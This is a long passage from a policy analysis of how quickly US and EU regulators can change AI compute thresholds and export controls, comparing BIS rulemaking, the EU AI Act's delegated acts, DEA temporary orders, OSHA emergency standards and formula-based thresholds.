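Courts can do more with fuller review, as Anthropic's other dispute that year shows. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the record behind the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk and called that record "slim". The judge found the measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's report (2026). The ruling did not settle the whole dispute, because the Pentagon had also used a different rule against Anthropic, and the company challenged that action separately in the federal appeals court in Washington.

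Anthropic also argued in the California case that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech. ECRA does not rule out that kind of claim against BIS. But a company would need evidence of the government's motive, which is hard to get when officials don't have to explain their decisions.

Moloney (2025) proposes a modest remedy for the Entity List, where companies face similar secrecy and long delays. BIS and the other departments involved would give each listed company the factual reasons for its listing and cite the part of ECRA they relied on. BIS could do the same for "is informed" letters, and could still send them just as quickly if the explanation followed soon afterwards.

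Light review is easier to defend for chip limits than for letters of this kind. BIS has to publish a general limit, and the same number applies to every company, which makes favouritism harder. Companies can check whether a chip is above 4,800 TPP, but Anthropic had no published standard for how resistant to jailbreaks Fable had to be.

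## Do rules made quickly last?

A limit that BIS sets without public comment lasts only as long as the government wants it to, because BIS can drop it as easily as impose it. BIS gave up on the AI Diffusion Rule 120 days after releasing it, and it suspended a rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms after six weeks. But BIS also skipped prior comment on its 2022 limits on chips for China, and those have survived, with revisions, under two presidents.

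### Why a domestic regulator is slower to repeal

The APA counts repealing a rule as rulemaking. An agency that had to take comments before setting a threshold must therefore normally take them again before removing it, and a court can review whether its reasons for the change are good enough. The car-safety regulators who lost in the Supreme Court in 1983 were trying to scrap a requirement. Courts may apply the same limits when an agency postpones a rule. In 2017 the EPA tried to suspend limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells for 90 days, and the federal appeals court in Washington treated the suspension much like a repeal and struck it down.

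Public comment slowed but did not prevent reversals of the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The Federal Communications Commission adopted the rules in 2015 after taking comments. President Trump took office in January 2017 and the Commission proposed a repeal that May, but the repeal did not take effect until June 2018, nearly 17 months after the inauguration. The Commission restored the rules in 2024 under President Biden, and a court struck them down in January 2025.

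A new government also has shortcuts for undoing rules. Under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities if the President signs, and the agency may not issue a similar one without a new law. Congress cancelled more than a dozen rules this way in 2017. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to claim good cause and skip public comment when repealing rules they considered unlawful. A threshold that a regulator finishes in the last months of a presidency is therefore at risk under either procedure.

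The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs no special procedure to loosen its rules quickly. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that eased chip sales to China, skipped public comment under the same section of ECRA as the rules that had restricted those sales. BIS also exempted it from the order that makes agencies repeal ten rules for each new one, on the grounds that the January rule mainly benefited national security.

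### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, and published it two days later. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said agencies had met over eight months to write it and had considered companies' views, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. But the Semiconductor Industry Association called the rule "rushed" and complained that industry had no meaningful say. Companies had until 15 May both to comment and to comply with most of the requirements.

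The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies, along with the United States, could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) sets out the main limits for everyone else:

- each country could generally receive up to 790 million aggregate TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s;
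- each buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

Data-centre companies that met strict security standards could get more. For those based in the middle group, BIS in effect wrote two years of updates into the rule by scheduling an increase in the allowance every quarter until early 2027. The increases were meant to keep their clusters about a year behind the largest ones BIS expected.

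The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No known model had used that much compute at the time. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were exempt, so the control would have narrowed as open models improved, without any action by BIS.

Gibson Dunn expected the new government to keep enough of the rule that companies should start preparing at once. That was a reasonable guess, because Trump had also called for tighter export controls. But on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Companies that had prepared early had wasted much of their effort.

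### Neither enforced nor repealed

After the announcement, the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of 12 May, concluded that it was, because it notified every exporter that the licensing duties no longer applied in practice. Under the CRA, Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress before it took effect.

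Commerce argued that it had only explained how it would use its enforcement discretion and begun a longer repeal process. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, but said the order to stop enforcing the whole rule was not preliminary.

The decision had little practical effect, and BIS went on ignoring the Diffusion Rule. ECRA's exclusion does not cover the CRA, so BIS has to send its rules to Congress like any other agency, but GAO cannot force it to. If a domestic regulator had suspended a rule like this, someone who lost its protection could have sued under the APA. Courts usually decline to review single enforcement decisions, but they are more willing to review a policy of not enforcing a rule against anyone.

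GAO also cited the APA's notice-and-comment provision when it described the steps Commerce still had to take to formally repeal the rule. But ECRA exempts BIS from that provision, so BIS could have repealed the rule in a few pages on the day of its announcement. No public procedure therefore required the 18 months. BIS had promised a replacement before the government had decided what the replacement should be.

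Exporters remained uncertain, and Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their sales against the rule even though BIS had publicly promised not to enforce it. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a later president could in theory pursue a company in 2030 for a shipment it made in 2025. The company would have a strong defence, since it had relied on BIS's promise. But BIS's regulations also forbid people to resell, finance or service goods that they know someone exported illegally, so doubts about one shipment could affect everyone who handled the chips afterwards.

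The half-repeal also caused the year of doubt about whether exporters still needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section of the regulations. A formal repeal could have restored the old text and settled the matter.

On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS issued its guidance two days later, on a Sunday. Some officials privately disagreed with the agency's view that the requirement had never lapsed, but lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) agreed with it.

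Nobody has published a count of the chips Chinese subsidiaries bought that year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

The November 2026 rule kept parts of the Diffusion Rule. It removed the control on model weights and most of the new exceptions, but Morrison Foerster point out that it kept an exception for companies that make or develop chips, and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips. It also addressed Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, a problem the Diffusion Rule had tried to solve. The government had dropped that earlier answer in May 2025 and had no other in force for 18 months.

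### Reversals on sales to China

The H20 controls changed even faster. BIS's letter of April 2025 stopped sales of the chip, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. The first came in August, reportedly in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The licence requirement stayed in place and officials began to approve applications, so BIS did not have to repeal anything. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the change brought Nvidia few sales.

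In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and also reads its memory faster. The January 2026 rule followed, and the government was willing to consider H200 exports nine months after it had blocked the H20.

The January rule didn't guarantee approval. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

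The ownership rule was the shortest-lived. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, and on some other blacklists, to any firm of which those companies together owned at least 50 per cent. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule took effect the day BIS released it.

Ten days later, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, on 30 October, and the two governments agreed to suspend their new measures for a year. BIS suspended the ownership rule on 10 November, after 42 days. The rule would return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again.

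BIS had invited comments on the ownership rule until 29 October, the day before the presidents met. They can hardly have influenced the outcome.

### What earlier comment might have caught

Public comment is good at finding drafting errors. In April 2024, less than five months after its 2023 chip limits took effect, BIS published corrections and clarifications. One change split an exception to the licence requirement in two, to clarify which sales exporters had to report to BIS in advance. Companies would probably have asked about this if they had seen a draft. They asked about the undefined term "operation" in the 2022 rule after it was issued.

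The Diffusion Rule had larger flaws. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) supported the rule's basic structure but criticised several details. The favoured group left out Poland, Israel, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allowance as much smaller countries. The rule also stopped the largest trusted cloud companies from putting more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. Carnegie thought this did little for security, since the companies already faced strict safeguards and a 25 per cent limit on computing power outside the favoured group.

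Cloud companies and foreign governments would certainly have raised these points in a comment period, but officials probably already knew about most of them. They chose the list of allies deliberately, and industry groups had attacked leaked details of the rule before its release.

Carnegie also argued that allowing 1,700 H100s a year without a licence was too generous, because small commercial users rarely need that many and a smuggler could collect far more through shell companies. It suggested a limit of about 300, doubling each year for three years to reach 2,400. Companies would not have made this criticism, so a regulator that hears mainly from the companies it regulates is unlikely to learn that its limit is too loose.

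Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she expected her successors to change the Diffusion Rule in response to comments, but BIS abandoned the whole rule before the comment period closed.

Proposing the rule first would not have saved it, because notice and comment protects a rule only once it is finished. If BIS had published it as a proposal in January 2025, the new government could have left it unfinished, as it did with the reporting rule for AI developers. Judging by the 0Y521 rule, BIS would have had to propose it at least nine months earlier to finish in time, and BIS had not yet written it then.

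### Stockpiling

The usual argument against seeking public comment is that buyers will stock up while the agency reads the comments. Export Compliance Daily reports that an official made this argument for the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The official said that before strict controls took effect, Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had stockpiled enough chips to supply its base stations for years.

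In March 2023 the Dutch government announced that it would restrict exports of certain chipmaking machines, and the restrictions took effect in September. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of that year to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was largely filling older orders, so stockpiling may explain only part of the increase.

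Buyers can anticipate a rule even when the government keeps it secret. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American controls. BIS released its new limits two months later. Surprise was still useful, because the government made the limits binding on Nvidia's most powerful chips within days, which would have cut off many of the orders still waiting for delivery.

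The case for surprise is weak for the way BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, however. Most buyers outside China had four months to buy chips under the old rules before the new limits applied, about as long as a generous comment period. BIS could have used those months to take comments on a proposal without giving buyers much more time, if it could have finished the rule soon afterwards. The case is much stronger when a limit takes effect at once.

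### When nobody knows the right number

Being able to reverse a rule quickly should help when officials are unsure where to set a threshold. If they set it too low, they can raise it before it does much harm, so they can act with less certainty. Notice and comment makes bad numbers hard to change as well as good ones, as OSHA's exposure limits from 1971 show.

The value of this depends on why the government changes its mind. The table lists the reversals described above.

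| Measure | Began | Government eased it | Time between | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of denial for chips as powerful as the H200 | October 2022 | January 2026 | 39 months | The President's policy on sales to China |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months | The President |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months | Trade talks and pressure from Nvidia |
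| 50% ownership rule | September 2025 | November 2025 | 6 weeks | A truce with China |

New evidence about what the chips could do does not seem to have driven any of these changes. Officials argued for selling the H20 on the grounds that Chinese developers would otherwise turn to Chinese chips, but they could have made the same argument in April. BIS has responded quickly to evidence at other times, most clearly in 2023, when it closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the H800. The exemption from comment makes it easy for BIS to change rules with or without new evidence, and does not require it to explain which it is doing.

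Frequent reversals also make the next limit less effective. A company that prepared for the Diffusion Rule has good reason to wait before preparing for another rule, and a foreign government has good reason to wait before adopting matching controls at BIS's request. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a limit that may last six weeks gives their owners little reason to change their plans.

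Tightening and loosening a limit also carry different risks. If BIS tightens a chip limit by mistake, companies lose sales, and some of their customers may switch to Chinese suppliers for good. If it loosens one by mistake, the chips sold in the meantime can keep training models in China after BIS reverses the change. A safety regulator that wrongly raised its training threshold would have the same problem once a developer had published the weights of an untested model. Skipping comment is therefore easier to defend when a limit gets stricter, but BIS's exemption covers both kinds of change.

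## Can a safety regulator be given a faster way to update thresholds?

Congress could let a safety regulator change a compute threshold in about two months instead of a year. Similarly, American drug law lets the government ban a new drug by temporary order while it works on a permanent rule. Other laws tie a number to a formula, let a regulator single out one company, or set a date for review. The European Union has a fairly quick procedure for changing its compute threshold, but the number has stayed the same.

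### Europe's procedure

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its developer. The Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Commission does so by a delegated act, which changes part of a law without sending the whole law back to legislators.

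The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the main steps:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments.
3. Either body has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.
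4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

If drafting and consultation took two months, a new threshold could take effect in about five months, or eight with the extension. Congress could not copy the third step exactly, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. Congress can require a waiting period before a new threshold takes effect, as it did with computer exports, but to block one it has to pass a law that the President signs or that Congress passes over his veto.

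Companies can challenge a delegated act in the EU's courts. In 2019 the Commission used one to classify some powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the scientific assessment contained errors, and the EU's highest court rejected the appeals in 2025.

The Commission has had the power to change the compute threshold since 1 August 2024. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that it planned to brief member states on an update in the summer of 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local companies. That November, the Commission proposed changes to several digital laws but not to the threshold. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Apple and Google, complained that the package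 was a missed chance to raise an "outdated" threshold, Euronews (2025) reported. However, the Commission did not need the package to raise the threshold, since it can change the number by itself.

An internal list of priorities from February 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and national governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of the European Commission's *Article 51* as of 27 July 2026, and there has been no sign of a new number since.

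That makes 28 months without a change to the threshold. If training efficiency tripled each year, it improved about 13-fold in that time. Procedure can explain at most eight of those months. The harder problem is probably that there are good reasons both to raise the threshold, because more models now exceed 10^25, and to lower it, because models below 10^25 are improving.

### An interim rule that needs no excuse

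BIS can put a limit into effect before taking comments because ECRA exempts it from the APA. Congress could let a safety regulator do the same for threshold changes and keep its other rules under ordinary procedure.

Congress would have to write this exemption carefully, because a later law overrides the APA's procedures only if it does so expressly. Federal health-insurance law lets officials issue "any interim final rules" they consider appropriate. In 2017 the government relied on that phrase when it let more employers refuse to cover contraception. A federal appeals court held the next year that the phrase did not excuse officials from taking comments first. (In 2020, the Supreme Court upheld the final rules that had replaced the interim ones.)

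A 2015 law on new medicines is a better model. A company cannot sell certain medicines, such as strong painkillers, until the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has decided how tightly to control them. Once health officials have approved a medicine and recommended a level of control, the DEA has 90 days to issue an interim final rule. The rule takes effect immediately, and the law expressly exempts the DEA from showing good cause. The DEA then takes comments, lets people request a hearing, and issues a final rule.

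A short deadline of this kind can also remove White House review. Mark and Scher point out that Congress can exempt an agency from that review explicitly, or implicitly by requiring a rule sooner than the review could finish.

Courts could still examine the regulator's reasons. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article about legal rules that rely on imperfect proxies, recommends that rules on compute thresholds clearly state their purpose. If the statute explained that the threshold exists to find models capable of serious harm, a judge could assess whether a new threshold serves that purpose.

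An interim rule can also stay in force for years without being finalized. The 2015 law covering the DEA requires a final rule but sets no deadline for it. Congress could solve this by making the interim threshold expire.

### Orders that lapse

Orders issued under the DEA's other fast procedure do expire. Under section 811(h) of title 21 of the U.S. Code, the government can put a substance in the most restricted category, Schedule I, if necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It publishes a notice with its reasons, informs the health department and waits at least 30 days before issuing the order. The order lasts two years, and the government can extend it for a third year while it works on a permanent listing.

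In 2017 the DEA used this power against chemical relatives of fentanyl, a very strong opioid. Makers had been avoiding the law by altering the molecule slightly each time the government banned a version, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit BIS's limits. The DEA therefore banned a whole class, defined by chemical structure. The order took effect on 6 February 2018, 39 days after the DEA published its notice on 29 December 2017.

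The DEA did not make the ban permanent before the order ran out in 2020. Congress extended the ban several times and wrote it into law in July 2025, more than seven years after the order. An expiry date gives an agency a reason to finish its work, but it can also leave legislators to choose between renewing a rule that nobody has properly reviewed and letting a dangerous gap reopen.

The 30-day notice can also give people time to stop a bad order. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would ban kratom, a plant that some people use for pain. After protests from users and members of Congress, the agency withdrew the plan six weeks later and asked for comments instead.

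Section 811(h) bars courts from reviewing a temporary order directly. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Touby v. United States*, partly because someone charged with a crime under the order could still challenge it in their defence. That would be a poor safeguard for AI developers, who would have to break the rule before they could challenge it in court.

OSHA's version, by contrast, allows full judicial review. If workers face a "grave danger", OSHA can issue an emergency standard that takes effect on publication, and it then has six months to produce a permanent one. Courts have blocked or struck down most of the emergency standards that employers have challenged. The best-known one required large employers to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested regularly. OSHA published it on 5 November 2021, an appeals court blocked it the next day, and the Supreme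 Court put it on hold in January 2022.

OSHA had to prove that there was a grave danger and that an emergency standard covering about 84 million workers was necessary. An AI regulator that asked a few companies to test more models would have an easier case if its statute required only credible evidence that the current threshold missed dangerous models.

### Numbers that move by themselves

If legislators write a formula for updating a threshold into law, they only have to debate the method once. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government if the deal is worth more than a certain amount. In 2000, Congress set that amount at $50 million and required annual adjustments for changes in the size of the economy, starting in 2005. Each January the Federal Trade Commission publishes a new figure, which takes effect 30 days later without a comment period. By 2025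 it had reached $126.4 million.

EU law on online platforms uses a formula that requires a little more human involvement. The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 per cent of the population. If the population changes by 5 per cent or more, the Commission must reset the user threshold to 10 per cent of the new population.

These formulas work because official statisticians publish the size of the economy and the population, and the people covered by the rules can't easily change either one. A formula for AI would need a similar figure. The three obvious candidates would each produce a different kind of threshold.

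The simplest is a fixed rate of decline. If T₀ is the starting threshold and a is the assumed yearly gain in training efficiency, the threshold after t years is

T = T₀ / a^t

A fixed rate would save the regulator from repeated rulemakings, but legislators would have to guess the rate in advance, and specialists disagree about it. The falling threshold would also cover more and more models. If it started at 10^26 in January 2027 and fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10^25 early in 2029. GovAI expects more than a hundred models above that level by then.

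A relative threshold rises with the compute used to train the largest models. For example, a law might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. When Grok-3 held the record at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a model trained with 10^26 operations would be covered at first but exempt about six months later, even though it would be just as dangerous.

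A relative definition therefore suits a law meant to watch the leading companies. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, and calls this "a moving relative benchmark". The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for AI developers read the AI Act similarly. They explained in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, because the Act focuses on abilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. A fixed threshold of 10^25 covers more companies each year, so it fits that assumption less and less.

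Relative thresholds are also easy to distort. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and a company that exaggerated its largest run would raise the threshold for everybody else. The regulator would need a legal right to the figures and a way to check them.

The third candidate is a measured rate, based on an adjustment Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for when a model matches earlier test scores with less compute. They would use a broad set of capability tests, which would be harder to game than a single test and wouldn't require knowing every danger in advance. They admit that nobody has settled which tests to use, and want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the number until that work is done.

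This formula is the most promising in principle, because it would respond to a sudden jump in efficiency, but it is also the easiest to attack in court. A developer would struggle to challenge arithmetic based on official economic data, but here it could dispute the choice of tests, the models in the sample and the estimates of their compute. If the regulator adopted the method by ordinary rulemaking and then applied it mechanically, most of those disputes would come at the start. Changing the tests later, once models had reached top marks on them, would reopen the dispute.

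### Adding one model at a time

A regulator can also keep the threshold unchanged and add individual models that fall below it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. It considers the model's benchmark results, size, training data and number of users, among other things. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

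In February 2026, the Commission put further work on the designation criteria among its lower priorities, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission could still designate a model without that work, because the Act already lists criteria.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies had to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023. The European Commission designated the first 19 services as very large platforms or search engines on 25 April, less than ten weeks later, and they then had four months to comply. The retailer Zalando challenged its designation in court that June and lost in September 2025, but the designation stayed in force during the case.

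American financial law uses both a size threshold and case-by-case designation. Bommasani and colleagues mention that US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision because of their size alone. A council of regulators decides which other financial companies to designate for closer supervision. It designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, but a federal judge overturned the decision in March 2016, partly because the council had not considered what the designation would cost the company.

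Because designation is a decision about one company, it doesn't require public comment, but the company can expect notice, reasons and a chance to reply. The regulator also has to know that the model exists. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations has no duty to report it, so the regulator may learn of the model's abilities only after release. Designation works well for a handful of unusual models, but if algorithms have improved so much that dozens of models below the threshold are dangerous, the regulator needs a new threshold.

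### A date for review

California relies on yearly recommendations to keep its threshold current. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the state's Department of Technology to advise whether and how to update the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10^26 operations that defines a frontier model. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

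Only the legislature can act on the recommendations. California's ordinary laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a change recommended this January could take effect in January 2028 at the earliest, unless two thirds of each chamber voted to make it urgent. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency reset the threshold by regulation each year.

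New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office within the state's financial regulator and gives it power to make rules. But the Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and an agency cannot normally rewrite a definition in a statute. The office would probably be on safer legal ground using its power to fill in details, such as what developers must report, than to change the threshold.

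Regular reviews have a mixed record. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* finds that agencies often treat them as a formality, although they often work well outside the United States. Since 1977 the EPA has had to review its main air-quality standards every five years. Yet it left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged until 2008, when it cut the limit to a tenth of the old level under a court-ordered timetable.

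In a study for the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose combining regular reviews with continuous assessment by regulators and experts. Continuous assessment would help most with preparing an update, which can take a slow regulator a year.

A review date works better if missing it has consequences. In 1984, Congress told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages, and barred companies from burying any untreated waste if the agency missed its deadlines. The EPA issued the last set on its due date in May 1990. An AI law could automatically cut the training threshold to a third of its level if the regulator misses a yearly review. Developers who disliked the cut would then have a reason to help the regulator finish on time.

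### Emergency power over a model

None of these designs would have been fast enough on 12 June 2026, when Commerce's letter to Anthropic led the company to withdraw two models within hours. Several proposals would give the government a power nearly as fast as that letter, with more safeguards.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants Congress to create an independent agency for AI security. Normally it would have 30 days to review a model before release. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency would carry out a 72-hour emergency review and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would check the finding, and the agency would have to publish or record a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and the company could go to court.

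The agency could also match its response to the severity of the problem. For a narrow jailbreak, it might require a fix and some monitoring. For a more serious one, it might restrict who could use the model. It would reserve a full emergency order for acute threats to national security.

Three days is very little time to test a model that its developer spent months examining. Rasser answers that the agency would only have to check a specific claim, using results it already held from the review before release. This is convincing for models the agency has already reviewed, but less so for a model that fell below an outdated threshold and was never reviewed. The agency would have no earlier results to compare, so even a good emergency power doesn't make up for a bad threshold.

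The Center for American Progress also supports a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. It wants these safeguards to apply whatever legal authority the government uses. Otherwise officials could avoid the new procedure by sending another export-control letter.

The case for relying on export controls is that they already exist, while Congress has not passed a frontier AI law and a new agency would take years to build. Commerce can act on secret intelligence and bind a company the same day, and a judge is unlikely to stop it while the danger is still unclear. The Center for American Progress strongly criticises the secrecy around the June decision but accepts that the decision may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. Some opponents of a permanent agency fear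 that the industry would capture it or that a president would use it against his enemies.

Rasser thinks the June episode shows that these dangers are greater without an agency. The shutdown was set off by a competitor's private report to a cabinet member, which nobody outside had checked. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed terms, fund it publicly instead of through industry fees, and require it to publish unclassified findings. These measures would reduce the risk of abuse, though a determined president could still appoint sympathetic leaders as terms ended.

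Export controls are also poorly suited to safety regulation, because they hardly apply to a model that a company trains and uses only among Americans. Officials who can act quickly also do not always do so. In 2023, Commerce Secretary Raimondo warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit, she would control it "the very next day". The government then took 17 months to restrict the H20.

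Commerce could keep using its letters for threats that involve foreign access, while a safety regulator could issue temporary orders for domestic models. The regulator's emergency power should cover any model regardless of its training compute, unlike the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act.

### A threshold ten times too high

Suppose that on 4 January 2027 a regulator with a threshold of 10^26 operations receives good evidence that models trained with 10^25 operations can help someone build a biological weapon. The table gives the date of each step under three possible laws. In the first column, the well-prepared regulator needs 364 days for an ordinary rule. In the second, the law copies the DEA's temporary orders, without White House review, and the timeline allows 30 days to check the evidence and write the findings. In the third, the law uses a formula based on capability tests, which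 the regulator recalculates every quarter.

| Step | Ordinary rule | Temporary order | Quarterly formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator finishes its evidence | 4 April 2027 | 3 February 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| White House finishes its first review | 3 June | None | None |
| Public sees the new number | 20 June | 3 February | 15 April |
| Comments close | 20 July | 5 March | None |
| White House finishes its second review | 17 November | None | None |
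| Regulator publishes the final text | 4 December | 5 March | 15 April |
| New threshold takes effect | 3 January 2028 | 5 March 2027 | 15 May 2027 |

A developer with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed needs about 58 days to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. The developer could finish six such models before the ordinary rule took effect, two before the formula changed the threshold, and one before the temporary order took effect. If efficiency tripled during the year, the ordinary rule's new threshold would be three times too high on its first day.

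The formula's date depends on whether the tests detect the problem. They would probably detect a danger that came from a general gain in efficiency, and in that case earlier recalculations would have kept the gap from growing to tenfold. They might miss a danger that came from an unexpected skill in biology. A formula with a fixed threefold yearly decline would not reach 10^25 until February 2029.

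The temporary order's 30-day notice is a weakness because a company with 100,000 H100s could use that time to train a model with 10^26 operations. The statute could remove the incentive to rush by applying the testing duty to every model above the new threshold that its developer had not yet released when the notice appeared.

The order would last until 5 March 2029. A well-prepared regulator could have its permanent rule in force 14 months earlier. The slower regulator, which needs 879 days, would finish on 1 June 2029, so the threshold would return to 10^26 for almost three months unless the regulator used the extra year. By then a new president would have taken office and could let the order expire. An OSHA-style six-month limit would run out in September 2027, before even the well-prepared regulator finished.

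If a developer sued over the order in March 2027, the court could stay it and bring back the old threshold. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the court to decide within, say, 60 days and keeping the order in force until then. The developer would have to test its models for up to two months under an order that might turn out to be unlawful, but that is a much smaller burden than withdrawing a model from the market.
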